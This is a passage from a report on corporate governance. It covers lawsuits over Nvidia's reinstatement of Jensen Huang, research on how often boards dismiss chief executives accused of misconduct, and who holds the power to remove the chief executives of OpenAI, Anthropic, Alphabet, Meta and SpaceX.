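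Jennis therefore concentrates on the reinstatement, when the directors did know. He argues that they breached their duties by accepting Trump's endorsement before their investigation had finished. This differs from the usual Caremark claim, and courts usually defer to directors on such decisions. The directors can point to the government's advice and their meetings with Huang. The McDonald's directors escaped liability because they had responded to misconduct once they learned of it, and Nvidia's had opened an investigation and accepted a resignation. Jennis would have to show that Nvidia's directors abandoned their judgement to please Huang or the president.

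Jennis must first show that at least six of the 11 directors (Huang and five others) could not fairly decide whether to sue. He argues that each vote to reinstate Huang proves that the board "acts at his direction". This is unconvincing, since ten of those directors had accepted Huang's resignation and then publicly refused to have him back. Friendships or business ties would be better evidence, although Delaware's 2025 amendments may make them harder to use against directors whom the company counts as independent.

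Damages are another difficulty. Jennis suggests that they might include a $290 billion share repurchase plan the board authorised in 2025, under which Nvidia may have overpaid because, he alleges, Huang's concealment had inflated the share price. But that loss would have come from the alleged concealment, months before the reinstatement, so it fits the claim against Huang better than the one against the directors who reinstated him. Delaware companies can excuse directors from damages for carelessness, but they cannot excuse officers in derivative suits, so Huang is also more exposed as chief executive than as a director. His spokesperson declined to comment on the suit.

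Shareholders have also sued in federal court in California. One filed a proposed class action against Nvidia and Huang on 9 November, alleging that they misled investors about national security and reputational risks, according to Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Over CEO's Fling With Suspected Spy*. Steve Schnipper filed a derivative suit on 18 November against Huang, Colette Kress and current and former directors. He alleges that Nvidia's proxy statements, the documents it sends shareholders before a vote, were false or misleading, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Derivative Suit Names Jensen Huang, Others* (2026). Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair* also reports an allegation that directors and executives made $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring red flags. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

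The Straits Times reports that the federal cases could cost Nvidia more than the Delaware suit. If Nvidia paid damages to investors who bought at inflated prices, its current shareholders would bear much of the cost. A derivative suit instead seeks money for the company from Huang and the directors.

### Replacing the directors

A board can be badly run without breaking the law, and the main remedy is then to replace its members. Tejal Patel runs SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds. She argues in *Nvidia shows what happens when a board forgets its job* (2026) that the directors neglected succession planning and the risk of depending on one person. They are unlikely to be held liable for that failure in a Caremark claim, but shareholders can vote against them.

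Shareholders could remove directors at a special meeting before the 2027 annual meeting, but BlackRock and Vanguard together fall just short of the 15% of shares needed to call one. Directors could also resign before then, as four did at WiseTech.

The annual meeting is a more practical opportunity because Nvidia's whole board stands for election each year. Shareholders can put up rival candidates, and federal rules now require both sides' voting papers to list all the nominees, so investors could replace two or three directors and keep the rest. They could also vote Huang off the board. That would not end his job as chief executive, but the remaining directors would find it hard to ignore.

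The board may change its own membership first. *NVIDIA's Board Is Reportedly Weighing a Shake-Up* (Pritchard, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Nvidia might add or replace directors. Pritchard notes that adding seats takes only one board vote, while replacing directors is slower.

Critics of the current board would probably prefer to replace directors, and half of the ten outside directors have passed the eight-year limit that some of these critics favour. But length of service is an unreliable test of independence. Jones, who joined in 1993, told investors that Huang was not coming back, and the newest directors voted the same way as Jones. A stronger complaint is that the long-serving directors had the most time to prepare a successor, yet when Huang resigned they had an interim chief executive and were still looking for a permanent one.

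Adding two seats would give outside directors who joined since 2019 a majority, seven of 13, without anyone having to leave. But the current directors, who again include Huang, would choose the new members.

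## What larger samples show about misconduct and dismissal

In 2018 Temin and Company, a New York crisis consultancy, counted 53 company founders who had been accused of personal misconduct in about a year. Of these, 35, or about two thirds, had stepped down, according to The Spokesman-Review's *It’s incredibly hard to fire a founder even if he deserves it*. The count includes only accusations that became public, and a board's response affects whether that happens, so the proportion may be different among all accused founders.

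### How a case gets counted

The founders probably came from the firm's #MeToo Index, a list of people accused of sexual harassment and similar misconduct. Green (2018) reported that the firm's researchers searched national news and included anyone with at least seven separate mentions. A year later the index had grown to 1,227 people, half of whom had lost their jobs, according to Temin and Company's *The Rate of "#MeToo" Accusations Has Slowed To Its Lowest Level* (2019). Only 227 worked in business, so the index's lower rate of job loss doesn't show that founders are easier to remove than other executives.

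Davia Temin, who runs the firm, called her list "the tip of the tip of the tip of the iceberg" in Bloomberg's *Woman Compiling MeToo Names Says They're the 'Tip of the Iceberg'*. She has said that organisations now settle more cases privately and don't always identify an allegation as sexual harassment when they report it. The count may also miss cases in which a board quietly kept its chief executive, since these attract less news coverage than the dismissal of a well-known one.

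This bias could be large. In an invented example, boards learn of misconduct by 200 founders and remove 40 of them, or 20%. If the press reports 90% of the removals but only 10% of the cases in which the founder stays, a researcher will find 36 removals and 16 founders still in office. That gives a removal rate of 69%, close to the one in Temin's tally. The bias can also make removal look less common than it is, because a founder who refuses to leave may attract years of coverage.

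"Stepped down" also covers very different outcomes. John Hewitt, who founded the tax-preparation company Liberty Tax, is one of the 35. In 2017 a law firm found "credible evidence" of inappropriate conduct by Hewitt in personal and business matters. He refused to cooperate with the investigation, and the board fired him as chief executive. But his special class of shares let him elect most of the directors, so he kept control for another ten months. Three independent directors, two auditors and at least two senior executives resigned. Hewitt agreed to sell his shares only after the Nasdaq exchange threatened to delist the company. The share price, which had fallen by as much as half, rose 26% on the news.

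### Accused chief executives who stayed

In *Scoundrels in the C-Suite*, Larcker and Tayan looked for chief executives whose behaviour was questionable but not strictly illegal. They searched news from 2000 to 2015 for 72 terms, including "affair", "lying" and "bully", and found 38 incidents with more than ten separate news references each. The chief executive lost the job in 22 of the 38 (58%). Larcker and Tayan had to judge which resignations were forced, and they counted any that coincided with the first reports or followed public pressure on the board.

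Questionable use of company money was the only kind of conduct that almost always ended in dismissal. Boards reached different decisions even about clear-cut misconduct such as a false qualification on a CV. Two of the dismissed chief executives later returned to their companies. The founder of First Marblehead, a student-loan company, came back after three years, and a major shareholder in the furniture retailer Restoration Hardware came back after one.

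The finance professors Brandon Cline, Ralph Walkling and Adam Yore used a larger and older sample, which covers 1978 to 2012 according to the public radio station WFSU. They collected 219 accusations of dishonesty, substance abuse, sexual misadventure or violence in executives' private lives, excluding anything connected with the company's business. *The Consequences of Managerial Indiscretions* (Walkling, 2017) reports that an accusation led to a 41% increase in the probability that a chief executive would leave. If that is a relative increase, an accusation would raise a one in ten chance of leaving to about one in seven. Boards did not fire most of the accused executives, according to *The Market Price of Managerial Indiscretions* (Cline, Walkling and Yore, 2018). Those who stayed earned about $400,000 less.

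The two studies differ partly because Larcker and Tayan included only cases that involved chief executives and received a certain amount of press coverage. Coverage puts pressure on a board, and a dismissal produces more coverage, so a sample chosen by counting articles tends to contain more dismissals. Larcker and Tayan's cases are also more recent.

Michael Nalick, Aaron Hill and their colleagues compared 59 cases of personal misconduct with 324 of financial misconduct in *Sex, drugs, and . . . financial restatements* (2025). University of Florida's *CEOs 5 times more likely to survive fraud than a personal scandal* reports that chief executives were five times more likely to be fired for personal than for financial misconduct. This probably means five times the odds, because about half of those involved in financial scandals lost their jobs, according to Greenhalgh (2025), in *Research*,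 and five times that probability would exceed 100%. Five times even odds is five to one, or a probability of about 83%. Hill's explanation is that a chief executive can blame a financial fraud on somebody else.

A broader count suggests that personal misconduct explains few chief executive dismissals, although Nalick also told Greenhalgh it was the main reason for them. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025) covers 2,705 departures from the 3,000 or so largest listed American companies between 2017 and 2025. Of these, 44, or 1.6%, involved allegations of misconduct, while companies cited performance in 20.4%. The firm scores each departure from 0 to 10 on signs of pressure, such as short notice or a missing explanation, and treats a score of 8 or more as a forced exit. About a third scored that high, so misconduct accounts for roughly one forced exit in twenty.

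Seven of the 44 cases involved relationships with employees. The true number of misconduct exits is probably higher, because 30.8% of all the announcements, like Nvidia's on 12 November, gave no reason for the departure. The count also leaves out every accused chief executive who stayed, so it cannot show how often boards dismiss the people they investigate.

### Whether founders get more protection

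The clearest comparison between founders and hired chief executives concerns accounting irregularities. Andrew Leone and Michelle Liu (2010) studied 96 newly listed companies that had disclosed them, alongside similar companies that had not. After the disclosure, 29% of founders lost the top job, compared with 49% of other chief executives. That is a large difference in the odds of keeping the job, though it would amount to only about ten people if the 96 companies were evenly split between the two groups.

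Finance chiefs were more likely to take the blame at companies run by a founder. The trade magazine CFO reports that, in irregularities it dates to between 1997 and 2006, when the chief executive kept the job, the finance chief left about 60% of the time under a founder and 30% of the time under a hired chief executive. Finance chiefs dismissed from founder-led companies were also less likely to face action by the SEC, and more likely to find another job, than those dismissed elsewhere, which suggests that some of them were scapegoats. Leone and Liu tested whether the difference arose because founders knew less about accounting, and found that this explained none of it.

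Founders are also less likely than outsiders to be fired when they perform poorly, according to *Founder Involvement in CEO Turnover* (Kowalewski, Majda-Kariozen and Socha, 2019), which examined 484 changes of chief executive between 2000 and 2015.

None of these studies compares founders with hired chief executives accused of similar personal misconduct. Temin's 66% for founders is higher than Larcker and Tayan's 58% for chief executives in general, but the two figures cover different years and define losing a job differently. Founders probably have some advantage in personal scandals too, since their votes and their perceived value to the company don't depend on the type of accusation. The advantage may be smaller than in accounting cases, where a founder can blame the finance chief.

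### Measuring the effect on the share price

In Larcker and Tayan's sample, shares fell by an average of 3.1% relative to the market over the three trading days around the first report of misconduct, though they rose at 11 of the 38 companies. Shares barely moved on the later news of a dismissal, with an average fall of 0.8% and a median rise of 0.1%. Cline and his colleagues found a loss of 4.1% when the accused executive was the chief executive.

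Investors dislike losing a successful chief executive more than losing an unsuccessful one. *Jensen Huang Just Resigned From Nvidia* (Tiarsmith, 2026) cites a 2021 study of 187 forced exits. When a company's shares had beaten the market under the departing chief executive, they fell 3.4% around the news. But *אפקט אנבידיה* (ליפשיץ-קליגר, 2026) describes a new study in which the departures of star chief executives mostly did limited damage to the share price. Apple's shares were fairly steady on the day Steve Jobs left.

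Such figures come from event studies, which try to separate the effect of one piece of news from whatever else moved the share price that day. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return that the market's movement would predict:

*abnormal return* = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *R*ₘ)

Here *R* is the share's return and *R*ₘ is the market's. Beta (*β*) measures how much the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and alpha (*α*) is its usual return when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from a period before the event. Over a single day alpha is usually tiny, so the examples below leave it out.

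On 23 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that Huang was back, its shares rose 31.48% and the S&P 500 rose 4.73%, according to Xinhua's *US stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). If Nvidia's beta is 2, a round number chosen for illustration, the market's rise predicts a gain of 2 × 4.73, or 9.46%, and the abnormal return is 31.48 − 9.46, or about 22.0%. On the company's value of roughly $3 trillion the previous Friday, that is about $660 billion. With a beta of 1.5, the abnormal return would be 24.4%. Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, used the whole 31.48% rise without adjusting for the market.

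### When the company moves the market

The calculation assumes that the market's return is independent of the news about the company, but Nvidia is too large for that to be true. Nvidia made up about 5% of an S&P 500 fund just before the rise, according to *Nvidia Just Lost Nearly Half Its Value* (Phillips, 2026), and the weekly figures in *Beneath the Index* (Der Stieg, 2026) imply about 6%. At 6%, Nvidia's own shares contributed 0.06 × 31.48, or 1.89 percentage points, of the index's 4.73% gain. The other companies therefore rose by (4.73 − 1.89) / 0.94, or about 3.0%. If we use those companies as the market and keep the same beta, Nvidia's abnormal return rises from 22.0% to 25.4%.

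An index that excludes Nvidia still reflects the effect of its news on other companies. Shares in its customers and suppliers also rose because Huang was returning, and the adjustment wrongly subtracts that part of their gains as ordinary market movement. If his return caused the market's entire rise, nothing should be subtracted and the abnormal return is the full 31.5%, or about $940 billion. Estimates based on the same day's prices can therefore differ by almost $300 billion. A researcher could compare Nvidia with companies that have little to do with AI, but their shares would be a poor guide to how Nvidia's normally move.

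The choice of dates matters even more. *Glad I've been diversified* (Ro, 2026) gives returns for the week in which Huang apologised and resigned, and Der Stieg gives them for the whole week in which he came back.

| Period | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Predicted with a beta of 2 | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week of the apology and resignation | −12.7% | +2.5% | +5.0% | −17.7% |
| Day of the reinstatement | +31.5% | +4.7% | +9.5% | +22.0% |
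| Whole week of the reinstatement | +19.9% | +5.6% | +11.2% | +8.7% |

After Monday's jump, Nvidia's shares lost almost 9% by the end of the week while the index rose slightly. The longer period includes investors' second thoughts about Huang, but also any other news about Nvidia. Measuring the decline from the shares' October high overstates what the scandal cost, because Ro's figures imply that they had already fallen about 22% before Huang apologised.

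Investors may also have expected Huang to return. If they gave his reinstatement a probability *p* on Friday, the price already included that share of the benefit, and Monday's rise reflected only the remaining 1 − *p*. For example, if the shares rose from 100 on Friday to 131 on Monday and *p* was 25%, they would have been worth about 90 with no chance of his return, ignoring the wider market. His return therefore added about 41 points, not 31. d'Assier (2026), in *Jensen Huang and the founder put*, argues that investors have learned to expect intervention and may be mispricing the risk of depending on one person. A put is a contract that protects its holder against a fall in price, and an expected rescue has a similar effect.

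### What investors can and cannot judge

Even a perfect estimate would measure only what investors expected Nvidia to be worth to its shareholders. That is useful to a board, which has a duty to consider it. A very large move in the share price is good evidence that investors thought the decision mattered, but weaker evidence about Huang's own ability, because some of the rise was probably relief about the government.

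A rising share price does not show that keeping an executive is lawful or safe for other people. Shares can rise because investors expect prosecutors to be lenient, even if the conduct was illegal. Harm to employees or to national security affects the price only to the extent that investors expect it to cost the company money through lawsuits, fines or lost sales.

Investors can also be wrong about the long run, particularly when important facts are still secret. A jump in the share price on the day a board keeps its chief executive cannot reflect problems that nobody has discovered. Walkling reports that companies whose executives faced accusations about their private lives were significantly more likely to manipulate earnings, or to face fraud charges or shareholder suits over unrelated matters. In Larcker and Tayan's sample, 45% of companies later had a significant governance problem unrelated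 to the original incident, although the study had no comparison group of companies without a scandal.

Long-run returns don't settle whether dismissal is the better choice either. In the study Tiarsmith cites, companies whose shares had beaten the market before they pushed out their chief executive trailed it by a median of 13 percentage points over the next three years. Some might have trailed it anyway, since shares that have done unusually well often do less well afterwards. Fortune (2015) reported that research by Cline and his colleagues found that companies that fired an accused chief executive performed just as poorly as those that did not. But boards with more independent directors and better oversight were far more likely to dismiss, and boards may dismiss more readily when the misconduct is worse. The companies that fired their chief executive might therefore have done even worse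 by keeping them.

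## Who can remove the chief executive at the leading AI companies

The studies of chief executive dismissals mostly cover companies whose shareholders elect the directors. A nonprofit chooses every director at OpenAI, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic chooses most of that company's directors. Founders dominate the shareholder vote at Meta, Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind) and SpaceX (which owns xAI).

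At all five companies, the board can dismiss the chief executive. The companies differ mainly in who can replace the directors to force or reverse a dismissal.

| Company | Who elects the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who could overrule that decision | Main change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | the company's board | the Foundation, by replacing directors | became a public benefit corporation in October 2025 |
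| Anthropic | a trust elects the majority; the founders' special share normally decides the rest | the board | the trust, by replacing its directors; founders and employees together can overrule the trust | founders gained 50.1% of general votes at the November 2026 listing |
| Alphabet | shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes | the board | Page and Brin, if they agree | no change of control |
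| Meta | shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes | the board | Zuckerberg | no change of control |
| SpaceX | shareholders; Elon Musk has a large majority of the votes | the board | Musk | took over xAI in February 2026 |

### OpenAI: one nonprofit, two boards

When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit whose board had dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman in 2023 became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received a stake of about 26%, then worth some $130 billion, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*.

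The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, reviewed the deal because they supervise charities. Both let it proceed on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains California's conditions. The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N. While it holds that stock, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors and can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or, with an exception for acquisitions, create shares that carry a vote on directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

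The word "sole" applies to appointing directors but not to removing them. Under Delaware's section 141(k), when one class of stock elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. Other shareholders might still be able to remove that director for cause, or in a way the company's charter allows.

If the company's board refused to dismiss a chief executive, the Foundation could replace directors with people who would. But mostly the same people would make both decisions, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an assessment by critics of the restructuring. The other two are Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Altman belonged to both boards when the restructuring took effect.

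Kolter and Christiano, the two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board, could still decide a close vote. If the company's board consisted of the nine shared directors and four of them wanted to dismiss the chief executive, they would lose by five votes to four. On the Foundation's board, Kolter and Christiano could give those four a total of six votes out of 11, enough under simple majority rule to remove the five directors who had outvoted them.

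Delaware required OpenAI to have, within a year, at least two Foundation directors who were not on the company's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026 met that condition about six weeks before the deadline. While at OpenAI, which he left in 2021, he helped develop one of the main methods of training language models. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could greatly reduce that risk. In July, OpenAI had added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to its boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*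 (Dina, 2026) connects their appointments with a possible stock market listing in 2027.

### The safety committee and the attorneys general

Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano also joined. Under the California memorandum, the committee can order the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. It has no authority over who runs the company. If the committee distrusted the chief executive, it could block one release after another, but it would have to persuade the rest of the Foundation's board to act against that person.

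Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and must receive the information its directors regularly get. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 complained that he did not keep them informed, and this access partly addresses that complaint. However, Kolter receives what managers give to the board, so a chief executive who withheld something from the board would also withhold it from him.

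When the company's directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's much weaker first proposal, in December 2024, would at best have required directors to balance the two, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign, called the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases "silver linings".

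The memorandum requires the Foundation to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, the loss of its right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It doesn't require notice before a chief executive is dismissed. It gives the attorney general no veto, but California and Delaware both reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments. An attorney general could therefore defend the Foundation's powers in court but could not force its directors to use them.

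### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form lets directors balance the public interest against profit but does not make them accountable to the public. The company set up the trust to provide some of that accountability. The trust has five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and serve one-year terms. The existing trustees choose new ones, consulting only the company.

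Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which has no economic value. Under the original design, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the share let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. It now lets them elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves, but they could replace the directors they elected if those directors refused to dismiss him.

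That majority depends on the trustees filling the trust's seats. In October 2026, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted four seats for the trust on a board of seven. One had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The trust's three remaining directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The other directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, as he surely would in a vote on his own dismissal. Even without his tie-breaking vote, the trust's three directors could not outvote the other three if all six attended.

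The trust also had an empty seat. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, had left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees who can hope for a senior job at Anthropic have a reason to stay on good terms with its chief executive, even if they own no shares, though Cuéllar's move does not show that he was too friendly to management while he was a trustee.

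### What the founders gained from the listing

Anthropic completed its public offering in November 2026. Two months earlier it had asked shareholders to approve voting control for its seven co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. A company the seven own together now holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. According to the filing, buyers of the ordinary Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

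The special Class F share gives the founders more lasting control than ordinary dual-class stock would. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owned about 240 million shares, and that 846.8 million shares were about 5% of the company. Together the seven owned roughly 10%. If their shares had ten votes each and all others had one, they would have about 53% of the votes. But each founder has pledged to give away 80% of this stock, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the equity and, at ten votes a share, 17% of the votes. The Class F share keeps its 50.1% however much stock they give away, and issuing new shares does not dilute it.

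Four of the seven founders must agree on how to cast that share's votes, so Amodei needs the support of three others. If no four agree, the share's votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The founders could vote Amodei off the board, provided he still holds a seat the trust does not fill, but he would remain chief executive unless the board dismissed him.

The Class F share lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Public investors will gain votes when the share lapses, but by default they will need cause to remove a director.

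### Who can overrule the trust

According to Anthropic's description of the trust, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company called this a failsafe for an experimental design. But it did not publish the trust agreement, and loops found no such mechanism in the company's charter. The charter allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share, but only with the trust's consent. A Wall Street Journal article, published in translation by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) just before the filing, also criticized the trust for operating under undisclosed rules.

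Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from Anthropic's listing papers that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no economic value and carry votes only on certain matters.

OpenAI's employees could only threaten to leave in 2023, whereas Anthropic has given its staff a formal role in a dispute between the founders and the trust. This could make such a dispute calmer, because employees who object to the trust's decisions have an alternative to resigning. But it also makes the trust least secure in a conflict over a popular chief executive whom the other founders support, which is when the trust most needs its independence.

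### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Zuckerberg is both chief executive and controlling shareholder of Meta. Because he holds shares that carry ten votes each, he could sell nearly a third of his 13.4% stake and still hold a majority of the votes. Meta's directors can dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them with directors who would reinstate him, either at the next shareholder vote or sooner if the charter allows written consents.

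Elon Musk is in a similar position at SpaceX, though not at Tesla, where he lacks a majority of the votes. Before SpaceX took over xAI, he held about 79% of SpaceX's votes and 42% of its equity. To bring him below half of the votes, SpaceX would have had to issue other people new votes equal to 58% of the existing total. xAI was too small for that, since it was worth about a quarter as much as SpaceX and Musk already owned much of it. His control also matters for any public commitment xAI might make. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but dropped that status in 2024.

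Google DeepMind is part of Google, so Alphabet's management can replace its head as it would any other senior employee. Alphabet's board can dismiss Alphabet's own chief executive. Page and Brin gave up their executive jobs in 2019 but remain directors, and together they have slightly more than half the shareholder votes. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed about a dismissal, the other shareholders could decide it.

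Founder control can make it easier to remove a chief executive who is not the founder. If Page and Brin supported a dismissal, Alphabet's directors would not have to fear losing their seats, even if other investors objected. WiseTech's directors had no such protection when they disagreed with Richard White, because he was the person they were judging and also the largest shareholder.

### The argument for a board with a mission

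Defenders of the OpenAI and Anthropic designs want directors who can act on safety grounds even when it costs shareholders money. A conventional board has little room to do so, but a public benefit charter is meant to let directors refuse even a very high offer for the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter in an Associated Press story republished by ABC News as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). He said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk unfit to own it, the offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties.

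The same reasoning applies to a chief executive who makes a company very profitable by taking risks with other people's safety. Shareholders may want to keep that person, as Tesla's investors have repeatedly voted to keep Musk. Directors chosen by a nonprofit or a trust can dismiss the chief executive without expecting to lose their seats in a shareholder vote the following year.

OpenAI's directors have clearer legal instructions than Anthropic's. On safety questions they may consider only the mission, while Anthropic's directors must balance the public benefit against the interests of shareholders and of everyone the company affects. But it is unclear whether dismissing a chief executive counts as a safety decision. WilmerHale, for instance, attributed Altman's dismissal to a loss of trust, not product safety. If OpenAI's directors dismissed a chief executive for misleading them about a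 safety review, they might have to argue over whether the mission-only rule applied.

Anthropic also defends giving its founders so many votes, writing in its filing that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL. Founders who have promised to give away most of their shares have less reason than other large shareholders to maximise the price. Their majority also protects the company from a hostile buyer who does not share its aims. Lichtenberg adds a financial argument from the University of Florida professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies that listed with dual-class stock since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years. That may be because investors accept such terms more readily from promising companies, and the figure does not measure safety.

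### The argument that control is nominal

Critics doubt that the people with these powers would use them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes one critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Weissman overlooks the events of 2023, when the nonprofit's directors used their strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not keep him out. Their failure supports Weissman's conclusion better than the lack of evidence he cites, because it suggests that a nonprofit can have complete legal control and still be unable to enforce a decision.

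*OpenAI Report Card* objects mainly to the shared directors, who have to put the mission first on one board while helping the company attract investors on the other. OpenAI agreed to train them every year in their separate duties, but the company's own compliance chief helps provide the training. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, praised the new structure. One practical advantage of a shared board is that its members know the business well and do not have to rely on second-hand accounts of what the chief executive told the company's directors.

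The Foundation's stake in OpenAI creates another conflict. Its shares and rights to more were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If a dismissal cut the company's value by a quarter, the Foundation would lose about $40 billion for its charitable work. Directors can reasonably treat that money as part of the mission, but a nonprofit that needs its company to be valuable is less likely to risk lowering that value than one that does not.

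Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The trustees' careers support this view. None of the current four made a name in AI safety, which Anthropic lists among the trust's fields of expertise. Kolter and Christiano give OpenAI's safety committee more of that knowledge. Experience of running large institutions may be more useful than technical expertise for deciding whether a chief executive has been honest, but trustees without technical knowledge will have more difficulty if the dispute is about whether a model is dangerous.

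Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that under the filing, trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can advise, and loops found that Anthropic must notify them before certain major actions. Because outside trustees control the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need a fully independent nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, sits on the committee under this exemption and so has a part in nominating directors.

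### Support when staff and investors resist

When a shareholder-elected board dismisses a chief executive, it can claim to act for the owners, and they may back it in a vote. Directors whose duty is to humanity have no electorate that could back them in this way. OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but still had to reinstate him, and the company's restructuring has not removed that weakness. The attorneys general strengthened the OpenAI Foundation's legal position, but legal conditions cannot make researchers work for a new chief executive.

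Anthropic's founders could give its board some of the support that OpenAI's board lacked. If most of them agreed that Amodei should be removed, employees would probably accept the decision more easily, and the people most able to start a rival company would support the board. If the founders opposed his removal, they and the employees would have both the informal power that defeated OpenAI's board and a legal way to overrule the trust.

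A company's finances also affect who can put pressure on its board. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash before the offering at $131 billion, and Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company expected to keep about $117 billion of what it raised. A company with nearly $250 billion can ignore an investor who threatens to withhold money, which WeWork could not do. But Mowshowitz also estimates that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, over three times as much. Several of the suppliers it will pay also own its shares. Broadcom supplies it with equipment, has offered to finance some of the payments and bought about $1 billion of its stock, and Google has also bought shares and offered financing. Suppliers could put pressure on a board, as Microsoft did in 2023, even without a vote over its directors.

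### Powers nobody has used

Anthropic's trust has appointed directors, including Narasimhan in April 2026, but there is no public record of its removing one. Nor is there a public record of any of the following:

- the OpenAI Foundation removing a director of the company against that director's wishes;
- OpenAI's safety committee halting a release that managers wanted to make;
- Anthropic's founders and employees overruling the trust;
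- either attorney general going to court to enforce the conditions on OpenAI.

Most of these powers are little more than a year old, and the founders' special share at Anthropic dates from November 2026. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

A power can influence a chief executive even if nobody uses it. Altman may accept a delay because he knows the safety committee could order one, and Amodei may consult the trustees because they choose most of his board. Outsiders cannot tell whether a chief executive is showing this kind of restraint or the committee or trust simply never objects. OpenAI's agreement with California requires public reports at least once a year on progress towards the mission. These reports could provide some evidence, but the first had not yet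 been published in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

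## What boards of AI companies can do before and instead of a dismissal

Neither OpenAI's board in 2023 nor Nvidia's in 2026 had a permanent successor ready when its chief executive left, and both soon took him back. Directors can prepare for a chief executive's departure long before anyone makes an allegation. They can also choose a sanction that limits a chief executive's power without removing them.

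SpaceX's directors may be limited to sanctions of that kind. Whitehead and Nash write that only the holders of its high-vote Class B shares can remove Elon Musk from the board or from his executive positions, and that he holds about 91.6% of those shares. If they are right, the other directors could not dismiss him even by a unanimous vote.

### A successor who could start on Monday

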